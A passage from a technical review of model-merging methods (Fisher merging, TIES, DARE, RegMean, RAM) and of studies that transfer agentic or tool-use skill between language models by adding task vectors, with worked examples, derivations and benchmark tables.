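The estimate is the parameter's Fisher information, which is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's predictions, averaged over a set of examples. A high value means a small change to the parameter would alter the predictions a lot. If the values are equal in every model, the formula gives the uniform average. If the first parameter in the example had three times as much Fisher information in A as in B, the merged update would be 0.6 instead of 0.4.

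Matena and Raffel tested this on three text classification tasks, merging five BERT models for each. The merged models did better than a plain average of the weights and about as well as averaging all five models' predictions, which takes five times as much computation.

The method needs data similar to each donor's training data, and measuring the Fisher information takes about as much compute as training on the same number of examples. It also ignores interactions between parameters, because a full matrix of them would be far too large to store. *Behavior Knowledge Merge* points out that the method doesn't prevent dilution either. B never changed the first parameter, but if its predictions depend on the base value, B's Fisher information for that parameter is above zero and reduces A's update.

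### TIES

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with two sources of interference: small changes that contribute little to any task, and changes with opposite signs. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the rule has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector $\tau_i$ to the $k$% of its entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. Call the result $\hat{\tau}_i$.
2. Elect a sign for each parameter by adding up the remaining entries: $\gamma_j = \text{sgn}\big(\sum_i \hat{\tau}_{i,j}\big)$.
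3. Average only the entries with that sign, where $S_j$ is the set of donors that have one:

$$\tau_{\text{merged},j} = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \hat{\tau}_{i,j}$$

The last step is to multiply the merged vector by $\lambda$ and add the result to the base. The election picks the sign with the larger total magnitude, even if fewer donors have that sign, although Song and Zheng call it "majority voting". For example, one entry of +0.9 outweighs two entries of −0.2 and −0.3.

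TIES leaves zeros out of the average, so A's 0.8 and B's 0.6 keep their full size. For the fourth parameter, B's +0.6 is larger in magnitude than A's −0.4, so TIES discards A's entry. This prevents the two from cancelling, but the merged model raises the parameter by 0.6, although A's training lowered it by 0.4. With two donors, TIES always keeps the larger entry when the signs conflict. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, merged two AppWorld agents whose changes agreed in sign no more often than chance. TIES therefore made an essentially arbitrary choice between the agents for about half of the parameters where both entries survived trimming.

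Trimming matters because the average is sensitive to tiny entries. If B had changed the first parameter by 0.000001 instead of zero, untrimmed TIES would average it with A's 0.8 and return 0.4. Trimming alone usually has little effect on performance. When Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the entries in eleven task vectors, average performance stayed about the same. But trimming can still remove something useful. In the example, keeping half of each vector deletes the change to the third parameter, the only one that both donors moved in the same direction.

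A single percentage also suits some donors better than others. *Behavior Knowledge Merge* describes a coding agent whose RL training changed only 3.2% of its parameters by more than 0.00001. If TIES keeps 20% of that vector, most of what it keeps is noise, which can dilute another donor's updates. This dilution happens only where the noise survives trimming and has the winning sign, so the paper overstates the problem when it argues that TIES inevitably shrinks updates made by only one donor towards $1/n$ of their size.

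Yadav and colleagues compared the rules on T5 models fine-tuned for seven text tasks and CLIP models fine-tuned for eight image tasks. "Tuned" means they chose the settings using validation data.

| Average score, % | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP, smaller | CLIP, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
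| Uniform average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher, tuned | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| TIES, k = 20 and λ = 1 | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |

Tuned TIES was the best rule in every column, but on T5-base it was only 0.7 points ahead of task arithmetic and 8.9 points behind the separate models. With fixed settings, TIES was 3.5 points behind task arithmetic on T5-base. A comparison between merging rules can therefore depend on how much each one was tuned.

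Removing parts of TIES one at a time lowered its validation score on T5-base. The score dropped by 1.5 points without trimming, 1.4 without sign election, 1.9 when zeros counted in the average, and 2.5 with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. Keeping the updates large enough seems to matter at least as much as resolving sign conflicts.

Better signs would still help a lot. In another experiment, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters for each of eleven tasks. Merging these parameters with TIES gave a score of 66.4. When they replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks, the score rose to 72.0, close to that model's own 73.1. However, getting those signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

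### DARE

DARE ("drop and rescale") thins out a task vector before another rule merges it. Yu and colleagues set each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divide the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat{\tau}_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \tau_j/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The rescaling keeps the expected update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\tau}_j] = p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau_j}{1-p} = \tau_j$$

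A linear layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the layer's expected output for any given input doesn't change either. The proof doesn't hold exactly for a whole network, because a network also contains nonlinear steps.

DARE drops entries at random to reduce overlap between donors. At $p = 0.9$, a given entry has only a 1% chance of surviving in both of two donors, so direct conflicts become rare. However, the random dropping also introduces error. In the first DARE row of the example, A kept its first and third entries and B kept its second and fourth. In the next row, each kept the other two. The mean of the two rows is exactly the sum of A and B, but neither row is close to that sum.

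A real layer adds up thousands of terms, so many of the errors cancel. The variance of one entry is

$$\text{Var}[\hat{\tau}_j] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau_j^2$$

which makes its standard deviation three times the original entry at $p = 0.9$ and about ten times at $p = 0.99$. If 4,096 entries contributed equally to the change in a neuron's input, the typical error in the total would be about 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 16% at $p = 0.99$.

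In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) dropped 99% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to BERT models and scaled up the rest by the standard factor of 100. The score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, fell from 56.2 to 4.3, and accuracy on a two-way sentiment task fell from 90.3% to 51.0%, about the level of guessing. Using a smaller factor recovered most of the loss, with scores of 49.0 and 85.6%. A smaller factor makes the expected update too small, but it also reduces the random error, which mattered more here.

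DARE also works poorly on task vectors with large weight changes, such as those that include long continued pretraining. WizardCoder is a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. When Yu and colleagues computed WizardCoder's task vector relative to Llama 2 and dropped just 10% of its entries, the HumanEval score fell from 63.4 to zero. Many entries of this vector exceeded 0.01, while those computed relative to Code Llama were usually below 0.0002.

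DARE's effect on merging is mixed even when the changes are small. Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-parameter models, one each trained for instruction following, maths and code. Adding DARE to TIES raised the instruction-following score from 65.9 to 72.5 and the HumanEval coding score from 22.0 to 29.3, but lowered the GSM8K maths score from 62.6 to 58.0. On BERT-style classifiers, adding DARE to five different merging rules changed the average score by between −0.03 and +0.84 points.

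### What a merge needs besides the weights

Merging rules also differ in what they need beyond the models' weights, and this determines whether a merge counts as training.

| What the merge uses | Examples | Training-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Averaging, SLERP, and task arithmetic, TIES or DARE with fixed settings | Yes |
| Weights and forward passes on data | RegMean, or any rule with settings chosen on held-out data | Yes |
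| Weights and gradient optimisation | Concrete Subspace Learning, WUDI | No, these are learned merges |

RegMean shows what forward passes can add. It records the inputs $X_i$ that reach each linear layer of donor $i$, then finds the merged layer whose outputs are closest to the donors' outputs in squared error:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i X_i^\top X_i W_i$$

This method has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient steps. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, it scored 73.2 on T5-large, about the same as task arithmetic.

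Fisher merging is a borderline case of training-free merging. It runs backward passes through the model to compute gradients, but uses them only to measure each parameter's importance. It still counts as training-free here because no gradient step updates any weight or coefficient.

A training-free merge can also involve a lot of selection. *Behavior Knowledge Merge* tried 18 combinations for TIES (six values of $\lambda$ and three trimming levels) and 24 for Fisher merging. Choosing the merged model with the best score is a way of learning from data, even without computing gradients.

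In a learned merge, an optimiser makes these choices. Concrete Subspace Learning uses gradients to learn which parameters each task vector should keep. WUDI optimises the merged vector itself to reduce interference, using the donors' task vectors instead of a data set.

Song and Zheng's survey shows how much the range of merging methods has grown. FroM, which needs no training data, derives its coefficients from the size of the weights, so they can differ between layers. Harmonizing Diverse Models uses the model's activations to set a merging weight for each layer, so it belongs in the middle row of the table. A newer version of Fisher merging tunes its merging weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that doesn't need gradients. Researchers now merge during training as well as after it. WSM, for example, averages checkpoints from a training run instead of gradually lowering the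 learning rate, the size of each training step.

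## Can agentic skill be added to a model that lacks it?

Thakkar, Boisvert and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal in *AgentMerge* that task vectors can carry agentic skill. They fine-tuned small models on successful trajectories from stronger ones and found that imitation did not reliably improve performance. The models also forgot earlier skills and lost some of their ability to reason. The researchers therefore proposed merging with "agentic vectors", which they report reduced the forgetting and helped the agents generalise.

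That remedy repairs models that have already trained as agents. Two papers from 2026 come closer to adding agentic skill from outside.

### Moving an RL update to new tools

RL is expensive for agents because they have to make many attempts in a working environment. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, wanted to avoid repeating it for every new set of tools. They call their method PaST, for "parametric skill transfer", and tested it on a closed-book version of ToolBench. The agent sees the names of the available APIs but no descriptions or parameters, so it has to know from its weights how to call them. The method has four steps, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

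1. Fine-tune the model on the documentation of the 111 APIs in one category, Movies. Then fine-tune it on the opening steps of ToolBench trajectories, which teaches the ReAct format.
2. Continue training that model by RL on Movies tasks. GPT-4o-mini stands in for the real APIs, checks each call against the documentation and returns a plausible result or an error.
3. Subtract the weights from before RL from the weights after it: $v = \theta^{\text{RL}}_{\text{Movies}} - \theta^{\text{SFT}}_{\text{Movies}}$.
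4. For a new category, repeat the fine-tuning of step 1 with that category's documentation, then add $v$ at full strength.

Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted an SFT model from a separately trained RL model. Here RL starts from the SFT model, so $v$ is exactly the change that RL made.

The RL reward added 0.1 points for a successful call, subtracted 0.1 for a failed call, and subtracted 0.2 for a badly formatted call or an invented API name. It added 0.2 for ending the task properly and subtracted 0.5 for running out of turns. GPT-4.1 then graded the outcome, adding one point for a solved task and half a point for a partly solved one.

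Adding the vector raised the average success rate on 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. If the vector had no effect and each category were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 20 rising would be about one in a million. Results for single categories are much less certain. Advertising rose from 0% to 16.7%, but it has only three test queries, so the gain is 1.5 successes in nine attempts over three runs.

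One example suggests what the vector changed. A user asks for download links for two Instagram posts, and the API returns a message that the account is private. The model without the vector then tries three API names that do not exist. The model with the vector tries the second link, gets the same message, and reports that the account has to be made public first. This is a modest agentic skill, and RL had trained it fairly directly, since the reward penalised invented names and favoured a proper ending. The vector cannot have supplied facts about the Instagram API, because RL had only involved Movies.

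The recipient already had some agentic skill, however. It had been trained on the documentation of its own tools and on the ReAct format, and it already solved more than a fifth of the tasks. PaST therefore transferred the improvement from RL to an agent that SFT had already built and that had no RL training of its own. Tang and colleagues did not report what the vector does for a model without this preparation.

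Tang and colleagues ran two further comparisons on LooGLE, a test whose documents average over 21,000 tokens. The model trains on a document and then answers questions about it from memory. It uses no tools, so these results concern the arithmetic more than agents. All scores below are for the same ten documents.

| Method | Accuracy, % | RL time per target document |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the target documents | 32.9 | none |
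| RL on source documents, then SFT on the target | 30.3 | none |
| Vector added first, then SFT on the target | 36.5 | none |
| SFT on the target, then vector added (PaST) | 44.6 | none |
| SFT, then 25 steps of RL on the target | 38.2 | 33 minutes |
| SFT, then 75 steps of RL on the target | 44.0 | 72 minutes |
| SFT, then 100 steps of RL on the target | 46.2 | 91 minutes |

The vector improved the score about as much as 75 steps of RL on the target, which would have taken over an hour per document on eight A100 GPUs. RL was still improving the score at 100 steps, so its lead over the vector might grow with more training. There is no such comparison for ToolBench, so it is unclear how close the Movies vector came to the gain from RL on the new tools.

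The order of the steps matters a lot. If SFT always changed the weights in the same way, adding the vector before or after it would produce the same model. The 8-point difference means that SFT made a different change once the vector was in place, and apparently damaged the skill. Huang and colleagues also got better results by adding their chat vector after the Chinese training.

Tang and colleagues extracted the vector in several rounds to make it less dependent on particular documents. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model on new documents, added the previous round's vector, continued RL and subtracted again. With ten source documents and a fixed number of RL steps, one round gave most of the benefit, reaching 42.9%, compared with 44.6% for two rounds, 45.3% for five and 42.1% for ten.

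### Do SFT and RL change a model in separate directions?

Tang and colleagues explain their results by a property of the weight changes. For each block of weights, they compared the change from SFT, $A$, with the change from RL, $B$, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}, \qquad \langle A,B\rangle = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

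A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. SQuAD, in the table below, is a set of questions about short passages.

| Pair of updates | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| SFT and RL, LooGLE | −0.0018 |
| SFT and RL, SQuAD | −0.0019 |
| SFT and RL, ToolBench | −0.0020 |
| SFT and SFT, different LooGLE documents | 0.031 |
| RL and RL, different LooGLE documents | 0.026 |

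They conclude that SFT stores knowledge and RL stores skill in separate subspaces, so that the two do not interfere. Their argument runs from weights to signals. For an input $x$, the two updates add the signals $xA$ and $xB$ to a layer's output. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions with variance $\sigma^2$, the average overlap of the signals is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(xA)(xB)^\top\big] = \text{Tr}\big(AB^\top\,\mathbb{E}[x^\top x]\big) = \sigma^2\langle A,B\rangle$$

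which is close to zero when the updates are nearly orthogonal.

Nearly orthogonal updates are poor evidence that two models have learned different kinds of ability. The two SFT updates both store knowledge, yet their cosine of 0.031 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so they are nearly orthogonal too. They do overlap more than the SFT–RL pairs, and the difference is real, since two random matrices with 4,096 rows and columns would typically have a cosine of around 0.0002. But both overlaps are very small. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that two models trained by RL had nearly orthogonal updates in almost every layer, even for the same task.

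Inferring uncorrelated signals from orthogonal weight updates also depends on the inputs being isotropic. Suppose one update changes a two-input neuron's weights by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1). These updates are orthogonal, and if both inputs vary equally and independently, the resulting signals are uncorrelated. But if the second input is nearly always zero, the two updates nearly always have the same effect on the neuron. Inputs in real networks do not vary equally in all directions, so orthogonal updates can still interfere.

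The order of training matters here too. *GRRR* (2026) measured how post-training rotates the main directions of the pretrained weights. When RL followed SFT, its rotations were nearly orthogonal to those of SFT, or slightly opposed. When SFT and RL each started from the same base model, their rotations were much more similar. One possible reason is that SFT has already made some of the changes that RL would otherwise make. These results support Tang and colleagues' decision to run RL after SFT, but they undermine the idea that knowledge and skill are inherently separate.

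A simpler explanation for why the addition does no harm is that the RL update is small. In the models studied in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the average length of an update was 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for RL, roughly 250 times smaller. SFT changed 93% of the parameters by more than 0.00001, and RL changed about 20%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which Tang and colleagues cite for their theory, found that RL also leaves a layer's singular values, the strengths of its main directions, almost unchanged. This held for agents trained on multi-turn tasks and tool use. A vector this small is unlikely to overwrite much of what the recipient learned through SFT, whatever the angle between the RL and SFT vectors.

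### Adding reasoning to an agent, or agency to a reasoner

In *M2A*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to improve a working agent's reasoning. Both source models, Agent-8B and Reasoning-8B, descend from Qwen3-8B-Base. They made Agent-8B by SFT on 30,000 coding-agent trajectories. Reasoning-8B is a public DeepSeek model fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, Agent-8B solved 44.0% of the issues and Reasoning-8B solved 0.2%. Reasoning-8B wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per step and stopped after nine steps on average.

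Their plain merge adds the reasoning vector to the agent with a coefficient $\alpha$. Writing out the agent's weights shows that the same sum has a second reading:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{agent}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{reason}} = (\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{reason}}) + \tau_{\text{agent}}$$

Adding some reasoning to an agent in this merge is equivalent to adding the whole agent vector to a reasoner of strength $\alpha$. The merged model solved 47.6% of the issues.

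Comparing that figure with Reasoning-8B's 0.2% isolates the agent vector's contribution only at $\alpha = 1$, where the recipient is Reasoning-8B itself. At any $\alpha$ below 1, the right baseline is the weakened reasoner $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{reason}}$, and Wang and colleagues report no score for it. They tried a range of $\alpha$ values and kept the one that scored best on the benchmark. Only a narrow range worked, and above it the merged model reasoned up to the length limit and hardly used its tools. Adding the agent vector to the base model alone gives Agent-8B, which scores 44.0%.

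Wang and colleagues' agent vector worked on a recipient whose weights included at least part of a large reasoning update, and neither that update nor the base model came from their agent training. This is still better evidence than PaST provides that agentic skill can be added to a model, because the vector includes the SFT that taught the agent loop. It does not show that the vector can turn a full-strength reasoning model into an agent.

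| Model | Issues solved, % | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-8B | 44.0 | 253 | 175 |
| Reasoning-8B | 0.2 | 1,801 | 9 |
| SFT on agent and maths data together | 41.1 | 347 | 150 |
| Task arithmetic | 47.6 | 837 | 87 |
| SLERP | 47.2 | 747 | 88 |
| TIES | 39.0 | 495 | 112 |
| DARE | 22.0 | 1,219 | 69 |
| RAIN-Merging | 43.2 | 263 | 170 |
| M2A | 51.2 | 327 | 178 |

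The model merged by task arithmetic solved more issues than Agent-8B, but it took half as many steps and wrote three times as much reasoning at each step. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the reasoning model's behavior displacing the agent's. They designed M2A to add reasoning without disrupting the agent's switches between thinking and acting.

The first stage finds the directions to protect. The researchers ran Agent-8B on about 300 coding tasks outside the benchmark and sampled 100 steps from successful and failed attempts. In each step, they recorded the hidden states (the activations passed into each layer) at the markers that open and close a stretch of reasoning or a tool call, and at the five tokens just inside each marker. A layer's agent-critical subspace is the span of the vectors recorded there, meaning all their linear combinations.

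The second stage removes the part of the reasoning vector that acts on this subspace. Let $\Delta W$ be the reasoning update to one weight matrix, and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span the protected subspace. The projected update is

$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \Delta W\,(I - QQ^\top)$$

Any protected hidden state can be written as $h = Qa$ for some list of numbers $a$. Since $Q^\top Q = I$,

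$$\widehat{\Delta W}\,h = \Delta W\,(Q - QQ^\top Q)\,a = \Delta W\,(Q - Q)\,a = 0$$

so the update has no effect on a protected state. It is also the closest such update to the original. For any other matrix $W$ with $WQ = 0$,

$$\lVert W - \Delta W\rVert^2 = \lVert W - \widehat{\Delta W}\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta W\,QQ^\top\rVert^2$$

and the last term does not depend on $W$, so the distance is smallest when $W = \widehat{\Delta W}$.

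Suppose a neuron has two inputs, the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the reasoning update to the neuron's weights is (0.30, 0.10). For the input (0.6, 0.8), this update would change the neuron's weighted sum by 0.26. Subtracting 0.26 times the protected direction from the update leaves (0.144, −0.108), which doesn't change the sum for that input. The remaining update still changes how the neuron responds to inputs in other directions.

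The third stage decides how much of the projected update to add, and where. The reasoning vector is larger than the agent vector in many layers, so M2A rescales it in each layer $l$:

$$\alpha_l = \beta\,\frac{\lVert\tau_{\text{agent}}^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert\tau_{\text{reason}}^{(l)}\rVert}$$

M2A merges only the layers where the two task vectors have above-average cosine similarity, which in Qwen3-8B were layers 14 to 28. A single number $\beta$ sets the merging strength for all these layers. The other layers keep Agent-8B's weights, so M2A clearly adds reasoning to an agent rather than agentic skill to a reasoning model.

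That average cosine was about 0.03, the same as between Tang and colleagues' two SFT updates, yet plain addition halved the number of steps. Evidently, updates that are nearly orthogonal can still interfere with each other in the model's behavior.

M2A solved 51.2% of the issues, 7.2 points more than Agent-8B, with slightly more steps and about 30% more reasoning per step. It searched more than Agent-8B before its first edit (25 searches versus 20) and made fewer edits overall (17 versus 20). Setting $\beta$ above about 1.2 lengthened the reasoning further but did not help, because more attempts ran out of context. Of M2A's three components, the projection mattered most, and little of the gain remained without it. RAIN-Merging, an earlier projection method that protects the format of a model's thinking in a single answer, added almost no reasoning here.

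Joint training did worse than merging. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the 30,000 agent trajectories plus 30,000 maths examples, and the resulting model solved fewer issues than Agent-8B. Changing the number of passes over the data from two to five made little difference. M2A's merge took about 2 hours on 8 GPUs, while the supervised fine-tuning that created Agent-8B took about 30 hours on 32.

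The proof covers only one layer at a time, for inputs inside the protected subspace. Later layers can receive inputs outside it, because attention brings in information from other tokens, whose hidden states the merge has changed. An exact projection could also remove too much. The inputs to most of a layer's matrices have 4,096 dimensions, and 300 sampled steps would yield more vectors than that. If those vectors spanned the whole space, the projection would remove the entire reasoning update from those matrices. The actual solver applies the constraint approximately, and the score varied little with sample size, at 49.1% with 50 steps, 51.2% with 100 and 50.8% with 300.

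*BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on merging agents one after another, also points out that an agent's actions determine what it observes next. One changed action can therefore lead a merged agent into situations that the original agent never encountered. Protecting Agent-8B's hidden states on its own trajectories does not guarantee good behaviour in those situations.

The size of M2A's advantage is also uncertain, because small changes to the merge can shift the score by about four points. Merging layers 16 to 25 gave 45.6%, adding layer 15 gave 49.6%, and merging only layers 17 to 23 gave 50.0%. The theory does not predict such jumps, so a four-point difference may have little to do with the method. The standard deviation over three runs was only 0.6 points, but it measures randomness in one model's attempts, not the effect of changing the merge. The researchers also tuned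 the merging coefficients on the benchmark itself.

M2A also raised scores in other tests, which makes a chance result less likely. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's SWE-bench score from 17.6% to 23.0%, and Qwen's score by 3.8 and 3.2 points with two other scaffolds (the programs that run the agent's loop). On GAIA, it raised the score from 73.3% to 78.8%, consistent with 121 and 130 correct answers to the 165 public questions. Plain task arithmetic lowered the GAIA score to 66.1%, and SLERP lowered it to 26.7%, so plain merging's modest success on coding tasks did not carry over to general ones.

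### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

M2A's agent lost some of its habits when the reasoning vector was too strong. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a much more severe loss in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes computer-checkable proofs in the Lean language. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B and trained it with SFT on about 1.8 million formal-maths examples, then with RL on Lean problems.

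Chung and colleagues tested function calling on BFCL. Their "non-live" average covers single-turn cases written for the benchmark, and "irrelevance" cases check whether a model avoids calling a function when none fits. ProofNet has 186 university-level problems, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Score, % | BFCL non-live | BFCL irrelevance | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
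| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 13.4 |
| Prover after SFT | 4.6 | 95.8 | 21.5 |
| Prover after SFT, + 100 tool-use traces | 83.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| Prover after SFT, + 18,000 traces | 80.2 | 49.2 | 28.0 |
| Prover after SFT and RL | 18.1 | 91.3 | 22.6 |
| Prover after SFT and RL, + 100 traces | 85.8 | 21.7 | 26.9 |

The SFT nearly eliminated function calling. In task arithmetic terms, the prover is Qwen3-32B plus a large maths vector with a coefficient of 1. That sum still includes whatever Qwen's developers had added to the weights to support tool calls, so a model can contain a skill's task vector at full strength and still hardly ever show the skill.

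Chung and colleagues first tried to restore tool use by merging the prover with Qwen3-32B. They used SLERP to interpolate between the two models in steps of 10%, then gave each merged model Lean problems and told it to use a search tool. As the share of Qwen3-32B grew, the models made more valid tool calls but proved fewer theorems, and no mixture did both well.

This result is limited evidence against merging. SLERP is nearly linear for models this closely related, so the sweep amounts to reducing the coefficient of the maths vector from 1 to 0. It shows that a single coefficient for the whole network cannot keep both skills, but it does not test adding a separate agentic vector to the prover or using a projection like M2A's.

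Fine-tuning the prover on 100 selected traces worked much better. No single model could both search and prove well, so the researchers had Qwen3-32B run the searches and the prover write the final proof. They kept only traces whose proof compiled and used a theorem from the search. Every trace called the Lean search tool and no other, but the prover's score rose to 83.8% on BFCL, whose functions deal with subjects such as weather and files. On ProofNet, the number of solved problems rose from 40 to 48, and 45 of those 48 proofs used a theorem from the search.

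Chung and colleagues conclude that the maths training suppressed tool use without erasing it. Their evidence is that a hundred traces worked about as well as 18,000, training on one format transferred to another, and models in the SLERP sweep mentioned tools before they could call them correctly.

The first reason is suggestive, but "100 traces" understates the training. The traces were carefully selected, and the model went through them 128 times. A capable model that had never used tools might also learn the form of a call from so many repetitions. The second reason is weaker because the two call formats are much closer than the argument requires. The paper describes the Lean calls as XML-style and BFCL's as JSON, a standard text format for data, but the sample Lean trace in its appendix contains a JSON object with a function name and arguments, wrapped in tags.

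The irrelevance scores are evidence against the idea that training simply uncovered the old skill. Qwen3-32B correctly refrained from calling a tool in 80.0% of irrelevance cases, but the prover trained on 100 traces did so in only 21.7%. Its training data contained no cases where a tool was unnecessary, so it learned to call one whenever one was available. It regained the ability to make calls but not the judgement about when to make them, which an agent also needs.

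The prover's RL stage provides a better argument for suppression. It raised the BFCL score from 4.6% to 18.1%, although Chung and colleagues report that it used only Lean data. Lean proofs seem unlikely to teach a model to call weather functions, so this training probably made an existing ability easier to reach.

### Supplying a skill or uncovering one

The same doubt applies to merging. A task vector might add information that the recipient's weights lack, or it might bring out a skill that the weights already support but the model rarely uses. The benchmark score rises in both cases. The difference matters for predicting when merging will work, because a vector that only brings out existing skills will fail on a recipient that lacks them.

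PaST looks more like uncovering existing skill. Its recipient already solved some tasks, and its vector came from RL, which reinforces the model's own attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for this. Under its assumptions, RL amplifies every strategy that the model already has and that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. An RL vector would then mostly contain preferences among existing strategies. Even so, those preferences came from the Movies training and were new to the recipient.

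In M2A's plain merge, the agent vector came from SFT on 30,000 trajectories, which can teach a model to do things it has never done. Reasoning-8B scored 0.2%, which suggests it had little hidden skill to uncover. But the prover's 4.6% on function calls would have suggested the same, and 100 traces were enough to raise it, so a low score does not prove that a skill is absent. The decision to call a tool can also be separate from the ability to call one, since Gong and colleagues turned most text replies into tool calls by adding one direction to a model's activations.

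Several controls could separate the two explanations, though some are informative only if they come out one way.

| Control | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Give the recipient worked examples in its prompt, or sample many attempts per task | If it matches the merged model, the skill was dormant |
| Add a random vector, or one from unrelated fine-tuning, with the same size in each layer | If it helps as much, the donor's skill was not needed |
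| Fine-tune a model that never trained on tools on the same 100 traces | If it learns as fast as the prover, quick recovery is no evidence of a dormant skill |
| Train the donor on an invented tool protocol, then merge | If the recipient follows it without instructions, the vector supplied it |

Testing the random vector takes little compute, and Ilharco and colleagues used one in their work on toxicity. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a control for their agents. But if the random vector failed to produce the skill, that would not prove the skill was new, because a dormant skill may also need the weights to change in one particular direction.

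The most decisive test would use an invented protocol, which could include an unusual call syntax and an arbitrary procedure for handling errors, such as always repeating a failed call once with its arguments in reverse order. No pretraining text would contain that procedure. If the merged model followed it over several steps on tools the donor had never seen, the task vector must have carried a procedure as well as a preference for using tools.

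Chung and colleagues' models would allow another test. Subtracting the prover's weights before training on the 100 traces from its weights after training gives a small tool-use vector. Adding this vector to a relative of Qwen3-32B that had never been trained on tools would show whether 100 traces are enough to create the skill or only to restore it.

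## Can several specialist agents be merged into one?

A developer who has trained separate specialists to write code, call tools and work through long documents may want one model that can do all three. With SFT, the alternative to merging is to pool the examples and train once. Pooling is harder with RL because the model trains on its own latest attempts, so every environment has to run throughout training, with its own tools and way of computing rewards. Training the specialists separately avoids having to run all the environments together, and different teams can do the training.

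*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (January 2026; ACL, July 2026) calls joint RL "impractical" for this reason, which is too strong. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as models whose developers ran RL on several domains at once, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models whose developers trained specialists first and combined them later. But joint RL is not an option for someone who has only the finished specialists.

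### How many parameters does RL change?

Merging rules for RL agents start from the observation that RL changes fewer parameters than SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96.0% of parameters stayed the same after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. *The Path Not Taken* used a test adapted to the number format of the weights and found wider ranges, 36% to 92% for RL and 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. However, an SFT model can change fewer parameters than an RL model. In *Sparsity Curse*, one maths model trained by SFT left 60% of its parameters unchanged, compared with 47% for one trained by RL.

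The cause is partly rounding, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. Models usually run on weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that registers is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate, one training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up.

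At each step in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the BF16 weights did not change. The set of weights that an RL update changes therefore depends on the number format, the learning rate and the size of each weight, as well as on what the model learned.

### RAM

*Behavior Knowledge Merge* introduced RAM (reinforced agent merging), a merging rule based on each agent's support, meaning the set of parameters that its training changed. The researchers used three public agents that other teams had trained by RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CURE for coding, ToolRL for tool use, and MemAgent for questions about very long texts. They counted a parameter as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001.

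| Agent | Parameters changed | Share of these that no other agent changed | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Tool use | 46.2% | 40.8% | 44% |
| Memory | 54.3% | 47.5% | 52% |

The last column shows the share expected if each agent's changes fell on parameters at random. The tool and memory agents' shares are close to this, but the coding agent's changes overlap with the others' far more than expected by chance. Rounding may be one reason, since small weights are easier to change in any RL run.

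Let $c_i$ be the number of agents that changed parameter $i$. RAM averages the updates that several agents share and keeps the unique ones whole:

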